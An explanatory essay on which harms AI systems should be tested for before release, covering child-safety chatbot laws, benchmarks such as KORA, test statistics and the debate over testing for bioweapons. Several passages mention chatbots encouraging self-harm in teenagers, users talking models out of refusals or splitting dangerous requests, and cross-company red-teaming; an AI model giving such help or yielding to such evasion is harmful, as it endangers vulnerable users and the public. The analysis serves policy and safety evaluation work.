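# Which harms AI should be tested for before release, from child safety to biological weapons and threats to governments

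## What a pre-release safety standard is and why some want it widened

A pre-release safety standard is a rule that names the harms a developer must test an AI system for before the public may use it. It also specifies how to run the tests, what result counts as failure, and what happens if a system fails. Governments have long applied such rules to medicines, aircraft and restaurant kitchens, but they are only beginning to write them for AI. Much of the early pressure for AI rules concerns children who use chatbots.

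Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, expects the list of harms to grow from there. He co-founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In a March 2026 TechCrunch interview headlined "A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen", he predicted that once companies have to test children's products before release, people will start adding tests for whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon and whether it could overthrow the US government.

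Tegmark is also working to bring about what he predicts. He argued for the same two tests in late 2025, in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Liron Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark wanted an AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. A company would have to show this agency that its system will not teach terrorists to make bioweapons. It would also have to make a convincing case that the system would not bring down the US government, and the agency would turn it away until it could. Tegmark often mentions child safety and these larger threats together. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview from July 2026, he complained that American law lets a company release both an AI girlfriend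 for 11-year-olds and a bioweapons assistant for terrorists.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in the same month as the interview. It lists 33 principles under five headings, and its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the strategist Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. One principle, on testing before release, compares chatbots to drugs and lists what to test for: increased suicidal ideation, worsening of mental health disorders, escalation of acute crises, and "other known harms". The principle does not mention biological weapons or the overthrow of governments, which are Tegmark's own additions.

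Other parts of the text address catastrophe, but not as something to test chatbots for. One principle forbids designing AI systems so that they can control weapons of mass destruction or resist shutdown. Another calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, and a third calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Reading "other known harms" to include bioweapons would be a stretch, because "known" most naturally refers to harms that chatbots have already caused, and the clause sits among principles about childhood, addiction and honest labelling.

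The declaration's website also reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) prohibited until someone proves it safe. At least 42% must therefore hold both views, which slightly supports the forecast. But these figures come from campaigners, and the headline results don't cover testing for weapons.

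### Why widen the list

The first step has broad support. More than 100 organisations and experts, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, have signed a joint statement on making AI safe for children, which the 5Rights Foundation presented as *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*.

Societies learn from accidents with most products. For example, legislators required seat belts after people had died in cars. Tegmark accepts this approach for most AI. In *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's edition of his debate with Ball, he argued that a few technologies are so powerful that even one mistake is too many, and that nobody could pay the damages afterwards. Ball agreed about the damages, saying that if a court held OpenAI responsible for a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the judgment would bankrupt the company without fully compensating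 the victims.

A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The story of AI might be this* argues that child safety failures and threats to governments share a cause, which is that nobody has solved the scientific problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. As evidence, the contributor notes that companies have had strong commercial reasons since 2022 to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide, and the chatbots still do it. If the argument is right, a chatbot's failure with a teenager is some evidence of how far to trust its developer's control over AI in other areas.

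Ball also expects the list to grow, but he worries that it would not stop at a sensible point. He argued in Shapira's debate that because AI is so general, democratic politics would be unlikely to limit an AI regulator to a narrow set of extreme risks. He could imagine a rule that a model must cause no job losses, which industries threatened by AI would use to block useful technology. He also doubted that the tests for extreme risks need to be required by law, because he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government.

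The forecast seems less reliable about the order of events than about their direction, since legislators turned to catastrophic risks without waiting for child-safety tests. Ball recalled opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about extreme cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then supporting the narrower SB 53 a year later, after new reasoning models had changed his estimate of the risk. In September 2026, Senator Amy Klobuchar was drafting a federal bill on nuclear and biological threats, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Child safety and catastrophic risk have so far been addressed separately, so widening would in practice mean combining them in one standard.

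### The five parts of a standard

Tegmark's favourite comparison is the health inspection of a sandwich shop, which includes every part of a safety standard. The rule covers businesses that sell food, the harm is food poisoning, and the test is a kitchen inspection. The threshold is somewhere below the 18 rats in his example, and the consequence of failing is that the shop cannot sell anything. Each part is harder to decide for an AI system.

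Proposed safety standards differ in which systems they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures, covers conversational AI that minors will foreseeably use. Other proposals define coverage by training compute, the total number of calculations that go into making a model. A Senate bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A companion app that runs on a small model would fall only under the template, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) sold only to research laboratories would fall only under the Senate bill. Anyone who adds harms to a children's standard also has to change which systems it covers.

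The second part is the harm itself, such as the increase in suicidal ideation that the declaration names. Tegmark has described two ways to choose harms, which are in tension. In one, the law bans the outcomes society does not want, such as bioweapons for terrorists, which he calls "very easy to define". For the other, he cites thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He says a rule against that particular defect would have been foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make companies measure every side effect and weigh the total against the benefits. This open-ended search may catch harms nobody expected, but it leaves a company less sure of what it has to show than a list of banned outcomes it can check itself against.

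A test defines the harm as something an evaluator can observe. For a children's chatbot, an evaluator might pose as a distressed fifteen-year-old in several hundred conversations and count the replies that make matters worse. Tegmark wants these evaluators to be experts with no financial stake in the company.

The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the standard requires safeguards, restricted access or no release at all. Tegmark's example is the law on nuclear reactors. As he describes it, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building, but can choose how to meet that limit. Ball replied that safety regulators generally ask for positive, checkable statements about components, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, because nobody can prove that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could yet write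 such statements for a system as general as a frontier model. If someone did produce a credible test with an acceptable pass mark, he said, he would gladly see it adopted, and companies would probably run it without a law. Much of the dispute about widening the standard is over whether such tests exist for the harms at the far end of the list, such as threats to governments.

The last part of a standard is the consequence of failing it. For the sandwich shop, this is a ban on selling until the kitchen is clean. For AI, it can also be a fine, a restriction to vetted users, or action after release. *Safeguarding AI* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, combined several of these. It would bar release until a developer has proved a system safe and effective for its intended use, then require continued monitoring, with possible removal from the market. The phrase "intended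 use" works well for a children's chatbot but badly for biological weapons, because no developer intends that use.

### Models and products

A safety standard must specify whether it tests the model or the product. A model is the trained system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A product is what the public uses, which combines a model with instructions, filters, age checks, monitoring and an interface. For example, GPT-4o is a model and ChatGPT is a product. One model can be used in hundreds of products, many of them from companies that had no part in training it.

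The difference changes what a test result means. A press report that the blogger Currier reposted describes an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI pushed each other's models to help with dangerous tasks. Anthropic saw worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The report cautioned that the results did not directly reflect public use, where extra safety filters apply. A good result for one product is also weak evidence about another company's app that uses the same model without those filters.

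Who is responsible also depends on the harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would place a duty of care towards minors on both developers and operators. For self-harm by minors, much depends on the operator, who decides how a companion character talks and whether it ever suggests a helpline. Whether a model can help with a biological weapon depends mostly on what it learned in training, for which the developer is responsible.

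### Behaviour tests and capability tests

A behaviour test measures how often a model or product does something harmful in realistic use. If a chatbot has a million conversations a month with teenagers in distress and gives a harmful reply in one of every 10,000, it gives 100 harmful replies a month. A standard can set a limit on this rate that the company must meet.

A rate is much less useful to a regulator for biological weapons, because hardly anyone in a realistic sample of users is trying to build one, and a single success could kill a great many people. A capability test therefore measures the highest level of capability that a determined person could get out of a model, with safeguards removed where possible.

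The same system can pass a behaviour test and fail a capability test. For example, a model might know a lot of virology, but its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and the product filters questions and answers. One team of evaluators sends the product thousands of realistic requests, a few of them dangerous. It turns the dangerous ones away and passes the behaviour test. A second team tests a version of the model without the filter or refusal training and gets substantial help, so the model fails the capability test. Both results are correct because the second test measures what the model can do without its safeguards.

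How a regulator should treat a split result depends on how well the safeguards hold against people trying to get around them. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biotechnologist who works on biosecurity, discussed this when he appeared with Tegmark in Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*. He said users can still talk models out of refusing, partly because a model can't check that a friendly user is who they seem to be. And if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or a thief copies them, the product's filters aren't included.

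Tegmark proposed removing the dangerous knowledge from the model so that users could not extract it. He predicted that a company expecting an outside examiner would leave advanced virology out of the training data and sell a separate version that included it to the few laboratories that need it. If the removal worked, the general model would pass both tests, but the specialist version would still fail the capability test. Esvelt wanted strict access rules for the riskiest expert uses, with users vetted in advance and every query logged.

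Conversely, a companion chatbot built on a less capable model may be useless to a terrorist but still encourage a lonely teenager to self-harm. It would pass a capability test but fail a behaviour test. Adding biological weapons to a children's standard therefore introduces a second kind of test, which often examines a different system and applies to a different company.

### The law in December 2026

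"No federal law requires risk evaluation before release," FLI wrote on 4 December 2026 in its summary of a bill of its own, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. FLI is an advocate, but its statement fits what others had reported in the autumn. In September the Hindustan Times reported little sign that Congress would pass a first law overseeing AI models, and House Speaker Mike Johnson was arguing that companies should police safety themselves, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). AI is not entirely unregulated, though, because a company whose system injures someone can already face a lawsuit, as Ball pointed out to Tegmark.

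Developers can submit models to the federal government for testing but don't have to. Some states have laws on chatbots that children use or on catastrophic risk, which California's SB 53 covers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do this.

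## How child-safety and consumer standards test for harm

Child-safety rules for chatbots borrow many ideas from the law on consumer products, such as toys and furniture. American companies can sell most of these goods without first passing a government test. If a product injures someone, that person can sue, and a regulator can press the company to recall it.

A manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable use, including predictable misuse such as people standing on chairs and toddlers chewing toys. Someone who sues usually has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A teddy bear has a manufacturing defect if a worker sewed one eye on badly, and a design defect if the company glued the eyes onto every bear when stitching would have held them. It can also be defective if the box has no warning about small parts. Courts can apply these rules because there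 is an identifiable victim, normally the person who used the product.

The rules are stricter for children's goods. A 2008 law requires companies to have an independent laboratory test toys and many other children's products before selling them. To check a toy for choking hazards, the laboratory drops, twists and pulls it as a child might, then checks whether any loose piece fits inside a cylinder roughly the size of a small child's throat. If a piece fits, nobody may sell the toy for children under three. A regulator can learn a lot from testing a few toys, because toys from the same production line are nearly identical. One good reply from a chatbot is much weaker evidence about the next, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

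With chatbots, families have mostly had to go to court after the harm. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes several cases. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion app, after her 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide, and agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted his family. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. A settlement like Garcia's does not establish what counts as a defect in a chatbot, so other developers learn little from it about what to test for.

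### What the rules for companion chatbots require

Of the main American measures, only California's SB 1119 requires a company to assess a companion chatbot before releasing it, and that duty begins in July 2027. The others regulate how chatbots behave in use or who may use them.

California's first law on companion chatbots was SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) noted that New York had already passed similar rules. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The company that offers one, known as the operator, must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in distress to a crisis service. If the operator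 knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

SB 243 bars an operator from letting its chatbot talk to anyone until the protocol exists, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the protocol works. The main check is the threat of lawsuits after release. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains.

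A stricter bill from the same year, AB 1064, would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. In practice, companies would have had to test for these behaviours before release to find out whether their chatbots were capable of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but said he wanted a new one the following year.

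Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot initiative that included new bans on which AI systems children could use. OpenAI had a rival initiative, which CalMatters (2026) described as largely reflecting existing law. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance (ways to establish a user's age) and banned targeted advertising, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Independent auditors would also have examined chatbots for risks to minors and reported to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Such audits usually cover products already in use.

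The sponsors soon halted the initiative, after a coalition of child-safety advocates and civil society groups criticised its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Legislators then built on its framework in SB 1119.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's public support, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Lawmakers named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a longer list. From July 2027, an operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before it makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California. (Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls the assessments annual, but the official digest of the law ties them to release.)

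The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm", according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The digest specifies no particular test or passing score, so an operator could apparently record poor results and release the chatbot anyway. That would be legally risky, because the law makes operators liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists self-harm content, romantic role-play and excessive flattery among these. Independent auditors must check that operators comply. The June draft would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, whereas the final law lets the attorney general request one for cause and keeps it confidential.

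Legislators also had to define harm. The June draft's definition included reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, and severe psychological harm that was reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". The chatbot's use also had to be the proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the injury for the law to hold someone responsible. These product liability terms suit a court looking back at one injury, but an evaluator reading a test conversation has no injury to examine and must judge which replies would be likely to hurt a child. Business groups had raised a similar difficulty in the spring, when *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from a group led by the California Chamber of Commerce, called defining harm "one of the most important, and difficult, tasks ahead".

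The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require companies to verify ages. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage children in sexually explicit conversations or push them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), but the full Senate had not scheduled a vote. In June, the sponsor of the House version was still trying to get a committee to take it up, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

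The GUARD Act does not require a test before release. An earlier draft would have given companies a strong reason to run one, because it made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. The committee softened that provision and narrowed the age verification requirement from AI systems generally to companion chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objects that the bill's definitions are unclear and that age checks threaten privacy.

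California has banned some products without waiting for a test. Governor Newsom signed SB 867, which imposes a four-year ban on making and selling toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16.

### How KORA tests a chatbot

Independent testing of chatbots is scarce. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) listed the lack of it among the obstacles to learning how much harm they do. Some groups outside the AI companies have started to build their own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for comparing models. One of them is KORA, which covers 25 risks in eight categories:

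- Physical and legal safety, including violence, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.
- Sexual content and exploitation, including grooming and unsafe sexual advice.
- Psychological and emotional safety, such as agreeing with a child's dangerous ideas, playing therapist, or encouraging the child to see the chatbot as a partner.
- Education, such as invented facts and help with cheating.
- Bias and hate, including extremist recruitment.
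- Social and family influence, such as encouraging a child to hide things from parents or excusing abuse at home.
- Online safety, such as unsafe handling of passwords and pressure to spend money.
- Development, such as doing so much of a child's thinking that the child stops trying.

The list covers far more than the suicides that prompted the lawsuits. Some of its categories overlap. For example, education and development both include replies that are too difficult for a child's age, with almost the same definition.

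KORA produces its tests in three stages. The first generates a short outline of a situation, called a seed, from the list of risks. A seed might describe a 12-year-old who has been skipping lunch and doesn't want her mother to find out. The second stage expands the seed into a detailed scenario and checks that it is valid. In the third, a language model plays the child and talks to the system being tested for three turns. The scenarios span three age groups, from 7 to 17, and ten motives a child might have for starting the conversation.

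A language model acting as judge then grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. In the example of the 12-year-old, a failing reply might suggest an excuse to give her mother, and an adequate one might decline to help. An exemplary reply might also ask how she is feeling and encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts. The judge separately grades seven features that can appear in a conversation on any topic.

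Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reported that the average model, among 32 from nine providers, failed in nearly half of the KORA scenarios. Each scenario contains a risk by design, while many real conversations contain none, so the result doesn't mean that children get a harmful reply in half of their conversations. The average also combines failures of very different seriousness, such as help with cheating and encouragement of self-harm. A regulator would learn more from KORA's grades for each risk.

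KORA has since tested 11 finished apps as well as models. It leaves each app on its default settings so the score reflects what a child would encounter. It runs four conversations for each of 26 risks, or 104 per app.

### What a clean result can show

If a company runs 3,000 test conversations with simulated teenagers in crisis and finds no failures, the chatbot's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for tests that find no failures. Dividing three by the number of tests gives the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence.

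If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations is (1 − *p*)^3000. When *p* is 0.1%, this chance is about 5%. It is even smaller at higher failure rates, so a company that sees no failures can rule those rates out with 95% confidence. It can't rule out 0.1% or anything below it. The three in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

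Across a million real crisis conversations, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures. The actual number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show this. A million is a realistic figure. According to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users each week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Lowering the limit to ten failures per million would require 300,000 test conversations without a failure.

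Smaller tests rule out much less. An app that passed all 104 of its KORA conversations could still fail in nearly 3% of such scenarios overall. KORA runs only four conversations per app for each risk, and an app that passed all four could still have a failure rate of just over 50% for that risk. (This figure comes from the full formula because the rule of three is too crude for so few tests.) Four conversations can still catch frequent failures. An app that fails half the time has a 94% chance of failing at least once in four attempts.

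The rule also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half the failures, the limit in the first example doubles to 0.2%. If real teenagers describe their distress in ways the simulated ones never do, the true rate could be higher still, and more of the same tests would not reveal it.

Compliance with AB 1064 would have depended on whether a chatbot was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. A company would have struggled to prove that its chatbot was not, because no amount of testing can show that a failure rate is zero. A limit on the failure rate would avoid this problem if the standard also specified how many test conversations a company must run. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures, which companies can take, but it leaves them and the courts to argue over how many failures are reasonable.

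### Harm that builds up over months

The main criticism of these tests is that they are too short. KORA acknowledges that its conversations miss effects that can develop over weeks of use, such as an emotional bond with the chatbot. It also warns that its simulated children may not talk like real ones.

Several of the lawsuits concern this kind of slow harm. Sewell's virtual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot continued through the last months of his life. Another family alleges that 13-year-old Juliana Peralta became intensely dependent on a chatbot that isolated her from her family. She died less than three months after opening her account.

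The Raine case shows how a short test could miss a harm. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT pointed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, many of those replies might have looked adequate to an evaluator who saw only three turns. His family complains that he could easily bypass the referrals and that the conversations continued anyway. An evaluator would have to read the whole history to find that failure.

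Testers have tried a few ways around the problem, including longer conversations. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KIDBench, a benchmark that tests how models respond to children aged 7 to 11. It combines single questions with longer exchanges with a simulated child, and grades the replies against criteria from developmental psychology. Longer exchanges can show whether a chatbot gives way under repeated pressure, but a few more turns are still very different from months of daily use.

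Another approach is to look for early signs of harm. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise risks to children, such as emotional dependence, before these turn into explicit harm. This takes fewer resources than simulating months of use, but it only works if the early signs predict the harm, and there is little evidence that they do. The Virginia report found a growing body of research linking chatbot use with emotional harm, but little showing that particular design features cause it across the population.

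The startup apgard ai plans to test how conversations develop. *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes its first benchmark, which uses KORA's software to examine teenagers' mental health in finer detail. In one scenario, a teenager wants to disguise restrictive eating in a food journal. A later benchmark will be "trajectory-based", grading the course of an interaction as well as individual replies. Someone will still have to decide how the simulated teenager changes after a month of talking to the chatbot, and there is little data to base this on.

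Some of that data will have to come from real use. SB 1119 requires an incident reporting system, which the attorney general will oversee. It also sets default limits on how long a child can use a companion chatbot and how much the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations, and only a parent can change them. These limits reduce children's exposure to harms that develop slowly and that testers can't yet measure before release.

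## Whether the case for testing carries over from children to catastrophes

Tegmark makes a forecast about what legislators will do and an argument about what they should do. The forecast is that once they accept the principle of testing children's chatbots before release, they will extend it to biological weapons and threats to the government. The argument has three premises:

1. If a product can gravely harm people, the company should have to show that it is safe before releasing it.
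2. A biological attack or the overthrow of a government would be graver than the harms that children's standards already cover.
3. Evaluators can test for those dangers before release.

If all three are true, a pre-release safety standard should cover both dangers. The forecast could still be wrong, because legislators often ignore good arguments, and it could come true even if the argument is bad.

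Tegmark sometimes defends regulation by comparing chatbots to people. In PoweredbyAI's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* (2026), a repost of his TechCrunch interview, he points out that a man who tried to persuade an 11-year-old to kill himself could go to jail, and asks why a machine should be different. The comparison carries over easily to weapons, since knowingly helping a terrorist is also a crime. But it mainly supports punishing companies after harm occurs, because people don't have to pass a test before they text a child. Tegmark bases his case for testing before release on the comparison with medicines.

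### How American drug law widened

Congress took more than half a century to build the system that Tegmark wants to copy. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned misbranded and adulterated drugs, but it didn't require companies to submit any information before selling a drug. The government had to prove that a drug's label was false before it could take the drug off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

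After the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about effectiveness, Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only if the seller meant to defraud the buyer, which was difficult to prove. A former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury ruled in his favour.

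The FDA recommended a complete revision of the law in 1933, but the bill stalled. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the manufacturer had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. If the FDA did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

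Thalidomide prompted the next expansion, in 1962. Meadows reports that the drug was associated with thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe, and that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market. Tegmark wrongly told Ball that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The correct history supports his argument better, since Kelsey could hold the drug back only because companies already had to apply before selling it.

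The 1962 law went beyond safety by requiring companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA to approve it explicitly. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that these changes would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence for drugs' effectiveness, and the publicity about thalidomide gave Congress a chance to act on these problems.

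This history shows that a country can require proof of safety before release, and that the requirement can prevent a disaster. It gives less support to testing for harms that have not happened yet, because Congress acted in 1938 and 1962 after people had been hurt. Tegmark wants legislators to act on biological weapons before there has been an attack.

### What delay cost

Requiring proof before release also leads to deaths when it delays a good drug. According to Econlib, beta blockers, which reduce the risk to people who have had a heart attack, reached Europe in 1967 but not the United States until 1976. The FDA was mainly worried that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics estimated that the drugs would have saved at least 10,000 lives a year, which would mean around 90,000 lives lost over the nine-year delay.

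In 1985, the economist Dale Gieringer tried to estimate whether the FDA's regulation did more harm than good. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' judgments about the FDA, includes his conclusion that delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the FDA's regulation prevented about 5,000 casualties, or 10,000 in the worst case. He warned that the data were uncertain. His estimate of the benefits compares the FDA with regulators in other countries, so it shows at most that American rules were too strict, not that a country would be better off without any testing. His paper, *New Drug Approval*, relies partly on a study by William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, who found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs than British doctors did.

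The best-known economic criticism concerns the effectiveness rule. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and that patients lost much more from this than they saved by avoiding useless drugs. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Tegmark's first premise only requires companies to show safety, so Peltzman's result does not refute it. But the result suggests that legislators can do harm by adding requirements to an existing approval system, as Tegmark expects them to do with AI.

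Some of the delay was avoidable. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA increase its staff for reviewing new drugs by 60%, and the agency committed to reviewing applications within ten months by 2002. It also gave people with life-threatening illnesses earlier access to promising drugs. An AI regulator could also reduce delay by hiring enough evaluators and testing only the systems that could plausibly be dangerous. Tegmark favours the second idea. In the debate that The Cognitive Revolution published, he said translation software should face very easy requirements, while a system that excels at designing DNA should face much more scrutiny.

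Ball's deeper objection was that approval systems lock in assumptions. The FDA expects companies to test drugs on large groups of people and judges the average results, which he thinks is a poor way to evaluate treatments tailored to one patient's cancer. Changing this is hard because an industry now depends on running the trials. The problem could be worse for AI, which changes faster than medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates seriously considering approval regulation for frontier models, but it also sets out measures governments should pursue before applying it.

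The harm caused by delay limits the premise that dangerous products should be shown to be safe before release, but does not refute it. The premise is most convincing when a mistake would cause irreversible harm too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and when testing takes weeks rather than years. Biological attacks would cause harm of that kind, but whether testing for them takes weeks or years depends on the tests.

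### Whether the catastrophes are graver

A pandemic started with an AI system's help could kill far more people than all the chatbot-related suicides so far. But a regulator deciding what to test for also has to consider how likely each harm is. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year if the annual chance of it happening is one in 10,000, and 10,000 deaths a year if the chance is one in 100. Teenagers' deaths have already led to lawsuits, while the expected toll of an attack depends almost entirely on which probability the regulator believes.

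Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such calculations are a bad basis for policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

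The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, replied that other serious risks have the same problem. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes that a quarter of forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Governments still prepare for nuclear war. The group also points to early March 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

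The reply is right that uncertainty about a risk is no reason to treat it as zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the risk of bioweapons as real. But that doesn't settle how much a country should spend on the risk, or whether testing AI models is the best use of the money.

### Whether anyone can test for them

The third premise faces four difficulties that hardly arise with medicines.

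**The victims are not the users.** In a drug trial, volunteers agree to take the drug and researchers count the side effects. Nobody can run such a trial for a biological attack, whose victims may never have used the model. Drug law can also fail to cover harms to bystanders. Ball gave the example of a gene-edited mouth bacterium that customers could pass to others by kissing. He said a company could sell it without consulting the FDA because the law classes it as a probiotic.

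But other laws protect bystanders before anyone is hurt. As Tegmark pointed out, scientists need approval and special facilities for work on some dangerous pathogens. Evaluators can check what help a model gives before an attack happens, as inspectors can check a laboratory's containment before its neighbours fall ill. Testing is still possible when the harm falls on bystanders, but evaluators measure capabilities instead of injuries. Bystanders arguably have a stronger claim to protection than patients, who can read about a drug's risks and refuse to take it.

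**The user may be an adversary.** Most patients want to get better and have no reason to defeat a drug's safety measures, but a terrorist using an AI model might lie about who they are or split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. The closest precedent in drug law is from 1982, when seven people in Chicago died after swallowing Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The FDA then required tamper-resistant packaging, even though the manufacturer had not poisoned anyone.

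The packaging rule requires a barrier that should leave visible evidence if someone breaks it, not a bottle that nobody can open. A standard for AI could be similarly modest, requiring safeguards to withstand expert attack for a set number of hours. The comparison is imperfect because tampering has to be repeated for every bottle, whereas a way around a model's safeguards can be shared online with thousands of people. A model could pass the test and be easy to exploit three months later, so companies would have to repeat the test after release. Drug companies also have continuing duties, such as reporting adverse events, because clinical trials can't predict all of a drug's effects.

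Catastrophes are too rare to measure as a failure rate. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million trials without a successful attempt to show that fewer than one attempt in 100 million succeeds. Even if it could run that many, it would need to know what real attempts look like.

Nuclear engineers partly solve the problem of testing for rare disasters by calculating the risk from failures they can measure. Nobody can run a reactor for 30,000 years to confirm that it melts down less than once in 10,000 years. But if the main cooling system fails once in 100 years and the backup fails one time in 100 when needed, both should fail together about once in 10,000 years. An AI developer could try to combine estimates in the same way, such as how often a model gives dangerous help and how often a filter misses it.

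Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the true risk only if they fail independently. A flood that disables both cooling systems makes the risk much higher, and an attacker deliberately looks for such weaknesses. Wording that gets a request past a model's refusal training may also get it past the filter, so multiplying the two rates could badly underestimate the danger. A capability test is a better reply because it doesn't depend on these rates. But if the model shows a dangerous capability, the regulator still has to judge how well the safeguards withstand an adversary.

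**Publishing the test may help attackers.** Publishing the scenarios in a benchmark for children's chatbots carries little risk. But a detailed biological test could reveal which knowledge matters most to someone building a weapon, and they could use a public ranking to choose a model.

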